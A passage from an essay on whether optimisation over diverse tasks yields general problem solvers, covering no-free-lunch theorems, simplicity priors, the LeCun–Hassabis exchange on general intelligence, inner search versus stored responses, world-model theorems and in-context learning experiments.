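The table also shows what a broader method gives up. Suppose the world contains functions that rise from *a* to *c* and functions that fall. The orders *c, b, a* and *c, a, b* are equally fast on the rising ones. But *c, a, b* checks both ends first, so it needs two looks instead of three on 100. It needs an extra look on 010, which neither rises nor falls, so the broader method gives up nothing if 010 never occurs.

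So a gain on some problems must come with a loss on others, but all the losses can fall on problems that nobody will ever have. The theorems therefore do not by themselves establish the trade-off that Beren traces to them, in which generality requires more and more resources. That trade-off may well exist, but it would have to come from limits on time, memory and data, and the theorem for search does not account for computing time or memory.

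### Simplicity as a universal bias

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) object to the uniform average. In two-label classification, the theorem implies that every algorithm gets half of the unseen cases wrong on average. They point out that on the same assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly objects that the theorems would make general intelligence "essentially futile", contrary to experience.

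Lattimore and Hutter propose weighting problems by simplicity, using Solomonoff's method from the previous section. This favours structured problems over random ones without favouring any particular kind of structure. They prove that some algorithm then does better than chance, though they call the advantage "possibly small" and the result extremely weak.

Their stronger result concerns an algorithm that picks the simplest rule consistent with the training data. It does well on any problem with enough structure, provided the training examples are well spread. Suppose the task is to label the sixteen four-digit binary numbers by their first digit. If the algorithm is trained on only the first eight, which all start with 0, the simplest rule is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. A random selection would very probably have revealed the right rule. The algorithm is also uncomputable,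 although ordinary compression programs can approximate its measure of simplicity.

The gain is even smaller for search. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) prove in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that a bias towards simple functions lets some algorithms outperform others on average. But they also prove that, under weak assumptions, no computable algorithm can do much better than random search. Legg's trick for defeating predictors suggests why. For any simple search algorithm, a short program can run the algorithm and place a function's only peak at the last point the algorithm checks. That function is also simple, so it keeps a substantial weight in the average.

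Wolpert replies that results like Lattimore and Hutter's just assume a particular distribution of problems, which is consistent with his theorems. He and Macready conceded in 1997 that no practitioner faces a uniform distribution, but they also showed that algorithms tie again if one averages over all possible distributions. Structure is no reason to prefer an algorithm unless one knows what the structure is and the algorithm uses it. In the example, knowing that the functions are "not random" is no reason to start at *c*.

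Both sides are right about the mathematics. The remaining, empirical question is whether the problems we care about share a kind of structure that a single learner can exploit.

### Evidence that one bias fits many domains

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested whether the labels in real datasets are a uniform random sample. Random data almost never compress, since at most about one string in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. If trained networks can compress a dataset's labels substantially, those labels are therefore not a uniform random sample. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks could do this for most of the tables they tried and for two standard collections of images.

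They then turned tables about airline delays and clicks on advertisements into pictures, with one pixel for each column, and gave them to networks designed for images. Such networks assume that neighbouring pixels are related, which is false in these pictures. The networks still predicted well, and a mathematical bound based only on how compressible the networks were accounted for most of their accuracy.

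Language models have a similar bias. Goldblum and colleagues measured the probability that GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned to number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to produce the sequence. Even with random weights, before any training, the older GPT-2 produced simple repeating sequences far more often than complicated ones, so training cannot be the only source of the bias.

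A single learner can also work well on problems that seem to need different learners. Goldblum and colleagues found that a small image network did better on small datasets and a large one did better on a large dataset. They combined the two, adding a penalty for relying on the large network, and the combination worked well on both the small datasets and the large one.

This is good evidence against the claim that each domain needs its own kind of learner. It is weaker evidence about problems in general, because people tend to collect a dataset when they already expect to find a pattern in it. Today's networks also do poorly on some simple problems. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the design behind most language models, do a bounded amount of computation on each input, and that other researchers found them failing on simple problems with a recursive structure. A short program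 can describe such a problem, but the network may be unable to run anything like that program.

What survives of the no-free-lunch theorems is the need for an inductive bias that fits the world. Wolpert expresses this with another formula. The probability that algorithm *A* reaches performance φ after *m* looks is

$$P(\varphi \mid A, m) = \sum_f P(f)\, D(f; A, m)$$

where *P*(*f*) is the probability that the world presents problem *f*. For a deterministic algorithm, *D* is 1 if the algorithm reaches φ on that problem and 0 if it does not. All the facts about the world are in *P*, and all the facts about the algorithm are in *D*. An outer optimiser such as evolution can improve the score by shaping *D* to match *P*. Nothing in the formula prevents one solver from matching many domains, but its generality always depends on the problems in *P*.

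### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

Two well-known AI researchers had a public exchange about the same issue in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only appears general. He said humans are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory and speed to explore the tree of possible moves, while a cat can do things that robots still cannot.

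Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around the problems it learns from, but said that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. This is true of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and Hassabis regards brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone science and the 747.

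In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete, meaning able to run any program. They argue that even if brains are, finite memory, time and attention limit them to a tiny fraction of possible problems. They write that we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots.

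LeCun has the better argument on Turing-completeness, because what a system could compute with unlimited resources tells us very little about what it can learn in a lifetime. Any laptop is an approximate Turing machine in the same sense, and nobody calls a laptop with no software generally intelligent. Levin search can in principle solve every solvable problem whose answers can be checked, but it is too slow to be useful.

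But the "tiny sliver" argument would count every system with limited storage as specialised, not just humans. Sixty yes-or-no features have about 10¹⁸ combinations, and a problem could require a particular yes-or-no answer for each one. For almost all such problems, no description is much shorter than the full list of answers, which would fill more than a hundred thousand terabytes. A brain fails on nearly all of them, but so does every other system with less storage than that. These patternless problems dominate the no-free-lunch average, and failing on them does not make humans specialised in any interesting sense.

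Chess is a better example of a blind spot, because its rules are short and machines play it far better than humans do. Hassabis's strongest evidence is that people learned to design aircraft and do physics with much the same brains as ancestors who never faced those problems. The two examples are compatible, because humans can learn a very wide range of things that evolution never selected for and still do some of them badly by the standards of a machine.

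### The case for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two reasons people call humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that a human can specialise in almost any task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They consider both circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then find that humans have it.

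Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history. He represents the limit of what human adaptation can achieve at chess, but ordinary computers now play far better, and writing a program that beats him is not especially difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good only by human standards. They also mention echolocation, which some animals do well and humans do not. The tasks that feel easiest to us, such as walking, mattered most for survival and have been hard for computers.

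They then sort definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) along two axes. The first is capability, which separates systems that can learn to do tasks from systems that can do them straight away. The second is scope, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They argue that a useful definition has to be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess, and that the popular ones each fail at least one of these tests.

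The case against intelligence that is general in the widest sense rests on the no-free-lunch theorems and an argument about energy. A system that spends a finite amount of energy on a finite set of tasks can reasonably be expected to outperform one that spreads the same amount over infinitely many, because the second system's energy per task approaches zero. This holds if the second system divides its energy equally, but it need not. Levin search, for example, gives each of infinitely many programs a fixed positive share of its time. But most of those shares are tiny, so the search still has to prioritise some programs, which is another form of inductive bias.

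For a finite set of tasks, the result depends on whether one compares a specialist and a generalist on a single task or on many. If both have the same energy *E*, the specialist can use all of it on its one task. That is the right comparison for someone who only wants to predict protein shapes. But for anyone who needs many different tasks done, the earlier break-even formula applies, and one shared method can use less energy than a separate specialist for each task. The convergence argument is about optimisers that need many tasks done, and the energy argument does not show that specialists do better in that case.

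Goldfeder and colleagues offer further support from several fields. Ecologists have argued that a generalist organism has traits suited to various environments but never the ideal combination for any one. Planning is intractable in the worst case, so an agent that restricts the situations it handles can avoid much computation. Training a network on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them, an effect called negative transfer. Some large networks reduce this effect by sending each query to a specialised part of the model, which Goldfeder and colleagues take as a sign that even these networks need some specialisation. They expect that an AI asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would do each less well than a specialist.

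Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure progress by how quickly it acquires new skills. One route they suggest is self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data. The other is a world model, which lets a system simulate the effects of its actions and plan accordingly. They do not want the field to settle on a single architecture, and they criticise models that generate text one piece at a time, because errors compound as the output gets longer. That criticism is strongest if later steps cannot correct earlier ones.

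### Is fast adaptation just generality?

An SAI would be able to learn everything humans can do, and more, so it would clearly count as a general intelligence in the working sense used here. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to that of François Chollet, an AI researcher who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. They object to his use of the word "general" and to his view that progress should be measured against humans. The disagreement about what an advanced system should be able to do is therefore mostly about the word "general".

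Hassabis had already accepted that finite systems specialise around the problems they learn from. People who expect general intelligence do not usually expect it to use the same method for everything. In Ruthenis's solar-system example, a general procedure produces a narrow model for the task at hand. An SAI that builds a specialised protein model on request would do much the same.

One substantive difference is over how such systems will be built. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best results from specialists that engineers combine. If the convergence argument is right, one shared solver will need fewer resources than separate specialists once the problems are diverse enough. Contests between specialists and generalists can test this.

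The other concerns measurement. Speed of adaptation does not distinguish a good learner from a system with a large stock of ready-made skills. A system with a thousand specialised skills may adapt to a new task almost instantly by selecting the nearest one, then fail on a task unlike any of them. The SAI measure would detect this only if the test included such tasks, so somebody still has to choose the range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the range to tasks with utility but leave utility undefined, which weakens their claim that SAI is easier to assess than its rivals.

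### Which kind of AGI could the convergence argument predict?

The definition with the widest scope is the one Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent and *E* is the set of all computable environments with bounded total reward. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, so simpler environments carry more weight.

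Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition as infeasible because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. Their objection applies to a perfect score, which only an ideal agent such as AIXI could reach, but the definition measures intelligence by degree. Because the environments' weights add up to a finite total, a finite list of environments accounts for 99% of that total, though the list depends on the choice of universal machine.

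The convergence argument gives only weak reasons to expect a high score on a measure that covers all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. Evolution and gradient descent select for performance on the problems they present, which are not sampled in this way. If real problems share a bias towards simplicity, as Goldblum and colleagues found, skills learned on them might carry over to some extent. But the measure also ignores how much computation an action takes. An agent that thinks for a billion years between moves scores as well as one that makes the same moves at once, whereas the convergence argument depends on limited resources.

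In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a standard based much more on human abilities. Their definition, as quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, requires an AGI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Hassabis similarly asks for a system that can do almost any cognitive task that humans can. Goldfeder and colleagues say such definitions are too narrow as a goal, and inconsistent because they treat the human range of abilities as general.

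Convergence could predict a system that solves a broad range of problems, but not one with the human profile of abilities, which reflects the history of our species and its schools. Optimisation in a different environment could produce an equally broad intelligence that failed a test of human abilities, perhaps because it had no language. A network trained on human writing is much more likely to develop the human profile, because the writing contains the problems humans care about. If such a network passed the test, that would show that optimisation can produce human breadth when people supply human problems, but not that it generally tends to do so.

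OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues object that economically valuable tasks are only a subset of all tasks, and that this subset keeps growing, which makes the definition hard to test. The bigger problem for the convergence argument is that a large collection of narrow systems could meet the definition without any of them being general. The argument would predict one general system only if most jobs had enough in common to make it cheaper than the collection. The definition also depends on prices, which can change without any change in what the systems can do.

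Chollet's 2019 definition comes closest to what the convergence argument is about. He measures how efficiently a system acquires skills over a stated range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks differ from those it has already seen. If two systems reach the same skill, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues call this inconsistent as a definition of general intelligence, because Chollet describes human intelligence as general only in a limited sense. But the no-free-lunch theorems require any such definition to state a range of tasks.

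Even here the prediction is conditional, because an outer optimiser selects for skill whether the solver learns it or has it from the start. Natural selection favours a foal that can walk soon after birth, but Chollet's measure would discount that ability as built-in knowledge. Selection favours efficient learning when new problems arrive faster than the outer optimiser can build in answers, or when there are too many answers for the solver to store.

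## Why would optimisation over diverse problems produce a general solver?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that as tasks become more diverse, a solver that searches at run time improves relative to one with fixed responses. The paper includes a small mathematical model of why.

### Tuning in advance or searching at run time

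The outer optimiser has a total optimisation power of *P* bits. The environment contains *N* kinds of task, each of which calls for completely different behaviour. Part of *P* goes into building a search procedure inside the learned solver. A procedure that contributes *x* bits whenever the solver meets a task costs *f*(*x*) bits to build. The rest, *P* − *f*(*x*), goes into tuning the solver's responses directly, and this tuning has to cover all *N* tasks. The solver can apply its whole search to whichever task it currently faces, so the total for each task is

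$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Hubinger and colleagues assume that the outer optimiser settles on the *x* that makes this as large as possible, subject to *f*(*x*) ≤ *P*.

One more bit of tuning on every task takes *N* bits, so improving the search is worthwhile as long as the next bit of search takes fewer than *N*. The model does not specify *f*. If, for example, *f*(*x*) = *x*² and *P* = 10,000, the next bit of search takes about 2*x* bits, and the best *x* is *N*/2, up to the point where the search uses the whole budget.

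| Kinds of task | Best *x* | Tuning per task | Total per task | Total with tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search adds 0.25 per cent to the total with ten kinds of task and doubles it with 200. Beyond 200, the solver relies on search entirely. The total still falls as the number of kinds of task grows. An optimiser that spent the same budget on a single task would reach about 10,000 bits, so the model gives no reason to expect a general solver to match a specialist with the same budget.

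The result depends on several assumptions, and Hubinger and colleagues call many of them questionable:

- Every task needs a wholly separate policy (a rule for choosing actions), so tuning for one task does nothing for the others.
- The same search procedure works on every task, and building it costs the same however many tasks there are.
- Bits of tuning and bits of search simply add up.
- The solver has enough time and memory to carry out *x* bits of search when it runs.
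- The outer optimiser can actually reach the best mix.

The first assumption matters most. Suppose that 200 tasks fall into ten groups and each group needs only one policy. Then *N* in the formula is 10, the best *x* drops from 100 to 5, and tuning alone does almost as well as the best mix. *N* should therefore count the different policies the tasks require, rather than the tasks themselves. Hubinger and colleagues concede that this number is vague, since tasks can be alike at one level of detail and different at another.

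The model assumes that the tasks have nothing in common and also that one search procedure works on all of them. Both assumptions can hold for problems whose answers differ but can be found in the same way, and the model fits problems of this type. For example, the same path-finder can solve two mazes whose routes do not share a single turn.

Many real-world problems also share subtasks, such as doing arithmetic or acquiring resources. In *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, tailcalled (2022) argues that general intelligence exists only because of this overlap. If every goal needed its own algorithm, no algorithm would be generally useful. A commenter objected that playing Go and factoring large numbers have no subgoals in common. tailcalled largely agreed, and pointed out that we use different algorithms for the two. A program that identified the problem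 and ran the matching algorithm would probably beat AIXI at both.

When tasks share subtasks, the toy model's case for search is weaker, because tuning a shared part helps with many tasks at once. Shared subtasks support a different kind of generality, which comes from a large stock of reusable tricks. tailcalled expects AI research to reach general intelligence by accumulating such tricks, even if intelligence has no simple core.

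Limited run-time computation also restricts how much search can contribute. With random sampling, 20 bits of search takes about a million tries, and 100 bits takes about 10³⁰. If the solver can do only 20 bits of search, the best total for 200 tasks is 68 bits rather than 100, and 48 of those come from tuning. Search can supply most of the total only if the solver has a much better method than random sampling.

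### A search that accepts any goal

A solver can also search without being general. A chess program compares thousands of positions before each move but can't plan a shopping trip. In a 2022 essay on general-purpose search, John Wentworth tries to explain why selection would favour a search that handles both. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. A complete problem solver would also have to gather information, build models and carry out its plans.

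His first argument is that training is more likely to end up at a compact solver, which depends on fewer of the network's parameters, than at a sprawling one with the same score. The parameters that a solver doesn't depend on can take any value, so a larger share of all possible settings produces a compact solver. If parameters were on/off switches, every switch that didn't matter would double the number of suitable settings. When the training problems vary, the solver has to handle all of them, and a few general parts use fewer parameters than many specialised ones.

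The second argument concerns subproblems. The route-finder described earlier can call itself on each leg of a long trip because it accepts any destination. A search hard-wired for the final destination could not plan the earlier legs this way. Wentworth concludes that even a system trained for a single objective benefits from a search that accepts other goals.

One difficulty is that efficient search relies on heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look, and these are usually specialised. Straight-line distance, for example, helps in planning a road trip but not in moderating an online debate. If every new problem needed new hand-tuned heuristics, a general search would be no more efficient than a collection of specialised ones.

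Wentworth answers that a solver can generate heuristics by relaxing constraints, which means ignoring some of a problem's restrictions and solving the easier version first. In a maze, for example, the solver can ignore the walls. The shortest path from any point to the exit is then a straight line, whose length is easy to calculate. The solver then puts the walls back and first explores the directions that lead to points with the shortest straight-line distance to the exit.

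The relaxed solution can also rule out routes. Adding walls never makes a path shorter, so the straight-line distance to the exit is a lower limit on the remaining distance. If the solver has already found a route of 50 metres, it can abandon any partial route that is 30 metres long and ends 25 metres from the exit in a straight line, without exploring it further.

The same method works on a trip to the grocery store. The shopper has to find the time, get to the shop, have enough petrol, and bring the frozen food home before it melts. If time is the tightest constraint, the shopper can start by looking only for a gap in the calendar, which rules out most plans, and then add the other constraints.

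Wentworth also notes that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Picking a time slot first helps a busy person plan meetings, holidays and workouts. In a maze with a long central wall and a single gap, knowing where the gap is helps with every route from one side to the other. A solver can therefore learn such heuristics once and use them for many goals, and it can store the solutions to subproblems that keep coming up.

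This is a good reply to the claim that efficiency and generality are incompatible, because relaxing constraints works on many kinds of problem and takes far less computation than trying every plan. But the problem must have useful partial structure. If a combination lock gives no feedback until all the digits are right, there is no easier version that would help you work out where to start. The solver must also know what the constraints are. And, as with Levin search, the technique's existence does not show that training would produce it.

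### A thousand games and many levels of description

*Agency As a Natural Abstraction* makes a similar prediction about an agent that has to play a thousand games. Ruthenis compares it with a collection of a thousand separate agents, one per game, plus a manager that recognises the game and picks the matching agent. The collection can play every game, but it uses a lot of memory on details that matter in only one game. He treats the single agent as a compressed version of the collection. All the separate agents have in common is that they win, so he expects compression to produce an agent that takes in a game's rules and outputs winning moves. Such an agent could probably play a 1,001st game without more training, whereas the collection would have no agent for it.

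The idea of a summary comes from Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. An agent is smaller than its environment and cannot store all of it, but most of the detail never reaches the agent. From across a room, you can see whether a door is open and roughly what it is made of, but the jitter of its atoms averages out before it reaches you. A natural abstraction is a summary that keeps only the information that reaches distant things. According to the hypothesis, the world has a limited number of good summaries, so different learners in the same environment should converge on similar ones. Ruthenis applies this to game-playing skills, arguing that changing rules act as noise that wipes out the details of each game's tricks and leaves only the ability to win.

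The analogy only partly supports his argument. A distant observer needs only the summary of the door, but "produces winning moves" describes what the solver should achieve without giving a method. Levin search would fit that description and still be far too slow. The argument works only if the games share a method of finding winning moves that is fast enough to use, and Wentworth's heuristics would have to supply it. A large network might also have room for a thousand separate sets of tricks instead.

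*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* gives a better answer to the point about room. Ruthenis imagines a platform game in which the height of the character's jump varies between levels, so the player only has to adjust one number. He then adds rules that interact. In some levels the jump button also fires a projectile, so jumping near a fragile vase is a mistake, and shooting an enemy while standing under a spiked ceiling is fatal. Twenty such rules, each on or off, give more than a million combinations. Storing a separate policy for every combination would take far more memory than learning the 20 rules.

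This makes *N* in the toy model grow exponentially with the number of rules, while the description of the environment grows only linearly. But the rules have to interact. If the best response to each rule didn't depend on the other rules, the solver could store 20 responses and use them together.

Ruthenis thinks the real world is like this because it has many levels of description. Cells, people, governments and galaxies all consist of particles, but nobody can predict an election from the rules for particles. Modelling human society particle by particle, without approximations, would take a computer larger than the Earth. We use higher-level models instead, and each has its own rules. Mathematics has the same structure. We treat the cosine function as an object with its own properties because that is far easier than thinking about it in terms of the axioms of set theory. Every new function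 or theorem adds another object of this kind.

No one working on a hard problem in such a domain knows in advance how many sets of rules will come up, so a solver has to learn new rules as it goes, even if it was trained only on mathematics. The argument therefore extends from many domains to a single rich one.

This argument applies only if success in training depends on those further levels. Ruthenis accepts that a network learns only the abstractions it needs to score well, which experiments on task diversity can test. A network that only has to predict tomorrow's temperature may need to learn only a few regularities, however many levels of description the atmosphere has.

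### What a competent agent must have learned

A solver needs some knowledge of what its actions do to plan or to relax a constraint sensibly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent with a certain kind of general competence must have acquired this knowledge, whatever its design.

The term "world model" is ambiguous, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses ranging from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly for an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability that the action leads to each possible next state. Their theorem has conditions on the environment, the goals and the agent.

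- The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and at least two actions. Its probabilities never change, and the agent can always see which state it is in.
- A goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions, either at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences of up to *n* steps, and a goal can also offer a choice between sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. The agent does not randomise.

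If *p* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices then determine an estimate of *p* with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 0.105 when *n* is 51, and about 0.0105 when *n* is 5,001. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it achieves a fixed fraction of the best possible rate on long enough goals.

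The proof works by giving the agent either-or choices. Suppose a door opens on some fraction of pushes, and we want to infer that fraction from the agent's behaviour. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open on at most 60 of 100 pushes, or press a blue button and then have the door open on more than 60. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely outcome. We repeat this with other numbers in place of 60 and note where the agent switches buttons. If it switches at about 70, the door opens on about 70% of pushes.

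Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour that varied in length. Although the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the length of the goals the agents could handle.

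The proof is most useful to the convergence argument because it requires competence at only a particular set of *n* simple goals. An accurate model would in principle let an agent plan for any other goal in the same environment. Training on a modest range of tasks could therefore give a network the knowledge it needs for a much wider range. Richens and colleagues show that short-sighted agents are an exception, because an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve at the very next step without its choices giving any information about the probabilities.

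The theorem does not settle whether the agent chooses its actions by search or by looking up stored responses. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and every history would determine the probabilities just as a planner's choices do, although the table never plans anything. Richens and colleagues likewise write that they prove that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it. The theorem also assumes a competent agent, so it doesn't show whether an outer optimiser would produce one.

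The model may also have gaps. With *n* at 51 and the same 90% success rate, the permitted error for an event with a probability of one in a thousand is about 0.007. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not know that the event can happen. The agent is also general only across goals in a single environment. Richens and Everitt showed in earlier work that adapting to changed environments requires additional, causal knowledge.

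*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the conditions, so the result also covers agents that randomise and agents that see only part of the state. The estimate is worse for agents that randomise, and they must achieve more than half of the best possible success rate. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a smaller family of goals can be enough. These extensions are useful because real agents rarely see everything, but they do not help answer the question about planning.

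### When stored responses are cheaper

Beren Millidge, who also wrote about the trade-off curve, describes the choice between search and stored responses in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimiser works out an answer to each new situation, as a chess program does when it searches a tree of moves. An amortised optimiser learns from many solved cases how to go straight from a situation to an answer. This learning takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little, and the initial computation is spread over all the uses.

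Suppose that learning the responses takes *T* steps of computation, that using them takes *a* steps each time, and that searching takes *d* steps each time. The stored responses are cheaper after *m* uses if

$$T + ma < md, \quad\text{that is,}\quad m > \frac{T}{d-a}$$

If learning takes ten billion steps, a stored response takes a thousand and a search takes a million, then stored responses take less computation overall after about ten thousand uses. Search takes less when problems are new or rarely repeat. A thousand games that each come up a million times are diverse in the toy model's sense, but an optimiser that counts run-time computation may still do best with a thousand sets of stored responses, provided they fit in memory.

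Stored responses are useful only as far as the network can generalise from its examples. Millidge notes that a chess program with tree search needs only the rules and a lot of computation, while a purely amortised player needs to learn from millions of games. Search has been less successful where there are very many possible actions, where chance plays a large part, or where the agent can see only part of the situation.

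The strongest game-playing programs have combined learned judgement with search. AlphaGo used learned judgements to decide which moves to explore and how good the resulting positions were. Millidge thinks humans are also hybrids, since we respond automatically when a task is familiar or we are tired, and plan when it is new and important. He expects advanced AI to be a hybrid that relies mainly on stored responses, though he says he is highly uncertain.

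He also doubted that the networks of the time could contain a powerful search, because they process each input in a fixed number of steps and cannot loop. He allowed that a search could form across several passes through the network if it could write notes to itself. Language models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering now do this routinely, so his point applies to a single pass but not to the whole system.

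### Does training favour compact solvers?

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) challenges the compactness argument more directly. Vendrov argues that people expect search because they think about how human programmers work. Programmers like short programs, and the shortest program for a problem is often a search that would take far too long to run. Bogosort is an extreme example. It sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten items. A slightly longer program can sort them with at most 45 comparisons.

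Gradient descent usually trains a network with fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov gives the example of a network with 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training adjusts the parameters to get the best approximate answer within those limits. A search would take computation and memory away from a better set of direct responses, so he expects training to produce a diffuse bundle of heuristics instead of a search.

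He allows that search might still work better in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. His argument also does not rule out other kinds of goal-directed behaviour. A thermostat compares the actual temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference without evaluating alternatives, and a network could contain a more elaborate controller of this type.

In the comments, Vendrov and his readers disagreed about whether gradient descent favours short descriptions. One reader argued, as Wentworth does, that simple behaviours occupy more of the space of possible parameters. Vendrov replied that this need not create much pressure towards simplicity. For example, if a network is a single square table of numbers, some tables have a simpler effect because they discard information, but a randomly chosen table almost never does. In his view, gradient descent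 finds networks that generalise because it favours functions that are small in a particular mathematical sense, which is different from having a short description.

Wentworth replied that search need not mean listing plans and checking them one by one. Human planners spend most of their effort on constraints, subproblems and analogies, and look at very few complete plans. Vendrov agreed with that description but said he would call such thinking "not very search-like". He also pointed out that some methods calculate the best answer directly without considering alternatives. Wentworth counted a method as search if it handles a wide class of problems, however it works inside.

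Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of a word. Wentworth's usage is more relevant to general intelligence, because a procedure that accepts unfamiliar goals is general whether or not it lists alternatives. But Vendrov's point about computation still applies under Wentworth's definition. Relaxing constraints and dividing a problem into parts also take computation, and a network with a fixed computing budget may score better without them.

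Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for short descriptions to favour inner search and a penalty on running time to work against it. A single large maze illustrates both effects. A list of left and right turns takes one bit per junction, so if the maze is big enough, a general path-finding program is shorter than the list. An outer optimiser that selected strongly for short programs might then produce a solver for every maze from this one maze, without any diversity of tasks. But the path-finder has to explore, while the list gives the route immediately, so an optimiser that selected for speed would keep the list.

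Whether optimisation produces a general solver also depends on the solver's form. A table that learns each answer separately can never learn to search, however diverse the tasks are. A network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a long computation, so it can implement search more easily.

Small improvements are unlikely to lead to Levin search, and the same may be true of inner search. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that much of a search algorithm has to be in place before it helps at all. The toy model can include this if the first 2,500 bits used for search achieve nothing, so that *f*(*x*) = 2,500 + *x*². Search then helps only when there are more than 100 kinds of task, whereas without this change it helps a little even with ten. Even with 150 kinds of task, an optimiser that never accepts a lower score might not get past those 2,500 bits.

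Ruthenis's platform game suggests how the barrier could be lower. A network that adjusts to jump height already scores better than one that does not. If the rules varied more, the network could gain by trying out a new combination of abilities and changing its responses based on the results. Experiments in the game can be fatal, so an internal model for rehearsing them would help further. A network that can rehearse responses has most of what it needs to plan. Each stage would have to raise the score before the next one existed. If the game's rules never changed, even adjusting to jump height would not raise the score.

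## What happens when the diversity of training tasks is varied?

A language model given the text "cheval horse, chien dog, chat" will usually continue with "cat", even without an instruction to translate from French. It infers the task from the examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this ability in-context learning.

Training produces this ability, but the learning happens when the network runs. This makes the ability convenient for testing the argument about diversity. An experimenter can fix the number of tasks in training and then give the network a task that was not among them. If the argument is right, a network should store its answers when there are few training tasks and switch to a general method when there are many.

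### A threshold in linear regression

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran this test on a very simple family of tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. Each example is eight random numbers and a target, which is their weighted sum plus noise. A small transformer sees a sequence of up to 16 examples and has to predict each target from the examples before it. The researchers varied the number of weight lists in training, up to about a million, while keeping the total number of training sequences at 128 million.

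They compared the network with two ideal methods. The memorising method stores every weight list from training and averages them, giving more influence to those that fit the examples so far:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_i p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

Here $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the inputs and target of example *j*, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The general method, ridge regression, stores no tasks. It calculates the weights directly from the examples and pulls them slightly towards zero to allow for noise:

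$$\hat{w} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

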